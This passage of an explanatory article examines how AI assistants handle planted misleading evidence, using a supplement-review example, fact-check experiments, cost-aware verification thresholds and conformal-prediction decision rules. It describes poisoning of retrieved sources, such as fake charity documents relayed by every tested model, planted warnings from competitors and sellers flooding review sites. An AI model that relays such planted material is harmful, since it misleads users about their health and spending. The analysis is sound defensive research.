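Performance varied greatly by topic. Without help, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten misleading health-care documents but relayed all ten from fake charities. Every model relayed at least nine of the fake-charity documents. Larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones from the same company. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

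Schlichtkrull wrote the fact-checks and warnings for the test, so the experiment shows that models can use correct ones but not that they can find them. The paper cites 2024 results in which the best automated fact-checkers judged 60–65% of real-world claims correctly. If a checker refuted that share of the planted claims and found nothing on the rest, the 19 models would still repeat about 57% of the planted claims on average. A fact-check that wrongly supported a planted claim could raise that figure.

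The rates also cover only misleading documents, so a model that rejected every document with a warning attached would get a perfect score, even if it rejected honest ones too. This matters because Pradhan and Goley found that instructions to check statistics made some models more suspicious of valid sources.

In expected-utility terms, a fact-check is new evidence about the claim, while a source warning lowers *h*. In the supplement case, a warning that lowered *h* from 0.95 to 0.5 should turn a recommendation into a referral. Schlichtkrull didn't ask the models for probabilities, so we can't tell from the test whether they reacted in proportion to the evidence.

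The assistant also has to judge the warning itself, because a competitor could plant one to block a recommendation.

### When is another search worth it?

Checking every claim thoroughly would make an assistant slow and expensive. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies systems that can run a quick, unreliable check and then decide whether to run a more expensive, reliable one. It proves that the best policy has two thresholds. The system accepts an answer if its score on the quick check is above the upper threshold, rejects it if the score is below the lower one, and runs the reliable check if the score is in between.

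The supplement case has the same structure, with referral as the best action between the 4% and 60% thresholds. A higher loss from harm lowers the 4% threshold, so the assistant refers more cases to the pharmacist.

In tests on mathematical reasoning and sequential decisions, the two-threshold method was about as reliable as running the expensive check every time, and it used that check much less often. It also limits the rates of wrongful acceptance and rejection, even if the quick check is inaccurate. The researchers did not test it on planted evidence, where the quick check may be the model's own impression of a page. Shah and Ozgur's models were often confident after reading a false article, so an assistant that used confidence as its quick check could skip the expensive check when an article is false.

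The assistant can also run another search before it refers the user. A search is worthwhile if the expected reduction in loss outweighs the time and effort it takes. Suppose the assistant has one "safe" review with an *h* of 0.9, so its best action is referral, with a loss of 0.4. The table compares three things it could find out next.

| What the assistant could find out | Expected reduction in loss |
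|---|---|
| The verdict of a second review, with its own separate 10% chance of being planted | 0.26 |
| Whether the first review is honest | 0.11 |
| The verdict of a second review, if the same seller may have planted both | 0.07 |

An independent second review is the most useful evidence because its verdict would probably be "safe", which would justify a recommendation. If one seller may have planted both reviews, the assistant would learn more by finding out who wrote the first. Harikumar and colleagues' method would lead to the same choice, since it selects evidence by its effect on the decision.

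If all the losses were ten times as large, each search would be worth ten times as much. A search is worth nothing if no result could change the advice. An assistant should therefore stop searching when the remaining sources are too weak or too closely related to move the probability of harm across a threshold, and give the best advice it can on the evidence it has. In the supplement case, that would often mean referring the user to a pharmacist. If the user can't reach one, the assistant should search longer, because referral is then a worse alternative.

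### Guarantees based on past cases

The safeguards described so far are meant to improve the evidence. *Conformal prediction* instead measures how often a model has been wrong on past cases and uses this to produce a set of possible answers. It can adjust these sets so that, for example, at least 95% of them contain the true answer.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) shows how to act on such a set. If the decision-maker knows only the set, the best rule is to choose the action with the least bad worst outcome across the states in the set. This maxmin rule takes the worst case over possible states of the world, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule takes it over probability distributions.

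The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays, using a scale on which higher numbers are better. Two of the four possible conditions scored as follows:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |

If the set contains both conditions, the actions' worst scores are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the rule selects more tests, which has the score of 4. Maximizing expected utility may lead to a different choice. If the probability is 60% for normal lungs and 40% for COVID-19, taking no action has an expected score of 6.0, compared with 5.6 for more tests.

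In the experiment, an expected-utility rule based on the model's calibrated probabilities chose no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. With a 2% error tolerance, Kiyani and colleagues' method cut this share to less than 10% and lowered the average score by less than 5%.

The comparison depends heavily on the scores, which make missing a COVID-19 case only slightly worse than testing a healthy person. As a result, maximising expected utility means taking no action whenever normal lungs are at least 57% likely. If taking no action for COVID-19 scored −20 instead of 0, that threshold would rise to 82%. Part of the cautious rule's apparent advantage may therefore come from scores that understate the harm of missing a disease.

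The rule can also allow too much risk. It judges an action by the result it achieves in all but a tolerated share of cases, regardless of how bad the remaining cases are. With a tolerance of 5% and a 2.7% probability of harm, it would recommend the supplement even if the harm were death. The developer has to set a lower tolerance when the possible harm is greater.

In the supplement case, a tolerance of 4% reproduces the expected-utility threshold for recommending. But the conformal rule would then advise against the supplement only when the probability of harm was at least 96%, instead of 60%, so a "harmful" review that put the probability at 69% would lead to a referral. A referral is safe for users who can see a pharmacist, but it weakens a warning that other users need.

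*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of the original guarantee, which holds only on average across all decisions. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions, refers 900 users and recommends a supplement to the other 100. A 5% tolerance allows 50 answers to turn out worse than promised. A referral has the same loss whether the supplement is safe or harmful, so all 50 could be recommendations, in which case half the users who received one would be harmed.

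Zhu and colleagues apply the tolerance to each action separately, which would limit the expected number of harmful recommendations to five. In two tests with real data, their method came closer to the target error rate for each action than earlier methods did, and its overall results were competitive. The method can be more conservative, because an assistant that can't meet the tolerance for recommendations must take a safer action.

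Neither method protects against a seller who changes tactics. Kiyani and colleagues' guarantee holds only if new cases resemble past ones as closely as if they had all been shuffled together. If sellers flood a review site after developers have calibrated the assistant on it, the assistant will keep recommending their products until someone updates the calibration. An expected-utility assistant with an outdated *h* would do the same.

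When past cases are a good guide, extra caution may be unnecessary. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) studies a worst-case rule for forecasts that are known to be accurate only in some respects. It proves that the rule becomes ordinary expected-utility reasoning once the forecasts pass one suitable test for each action. An assistant that can recommend a supplement, advise against it or refer the user elsewhere would need three tests, one of which would check whether the supplements it recommends turn out to be harmful as often as it predicted. Developers would have to repeat the tests regularly, because a seller may have started planting reviews since the last round.
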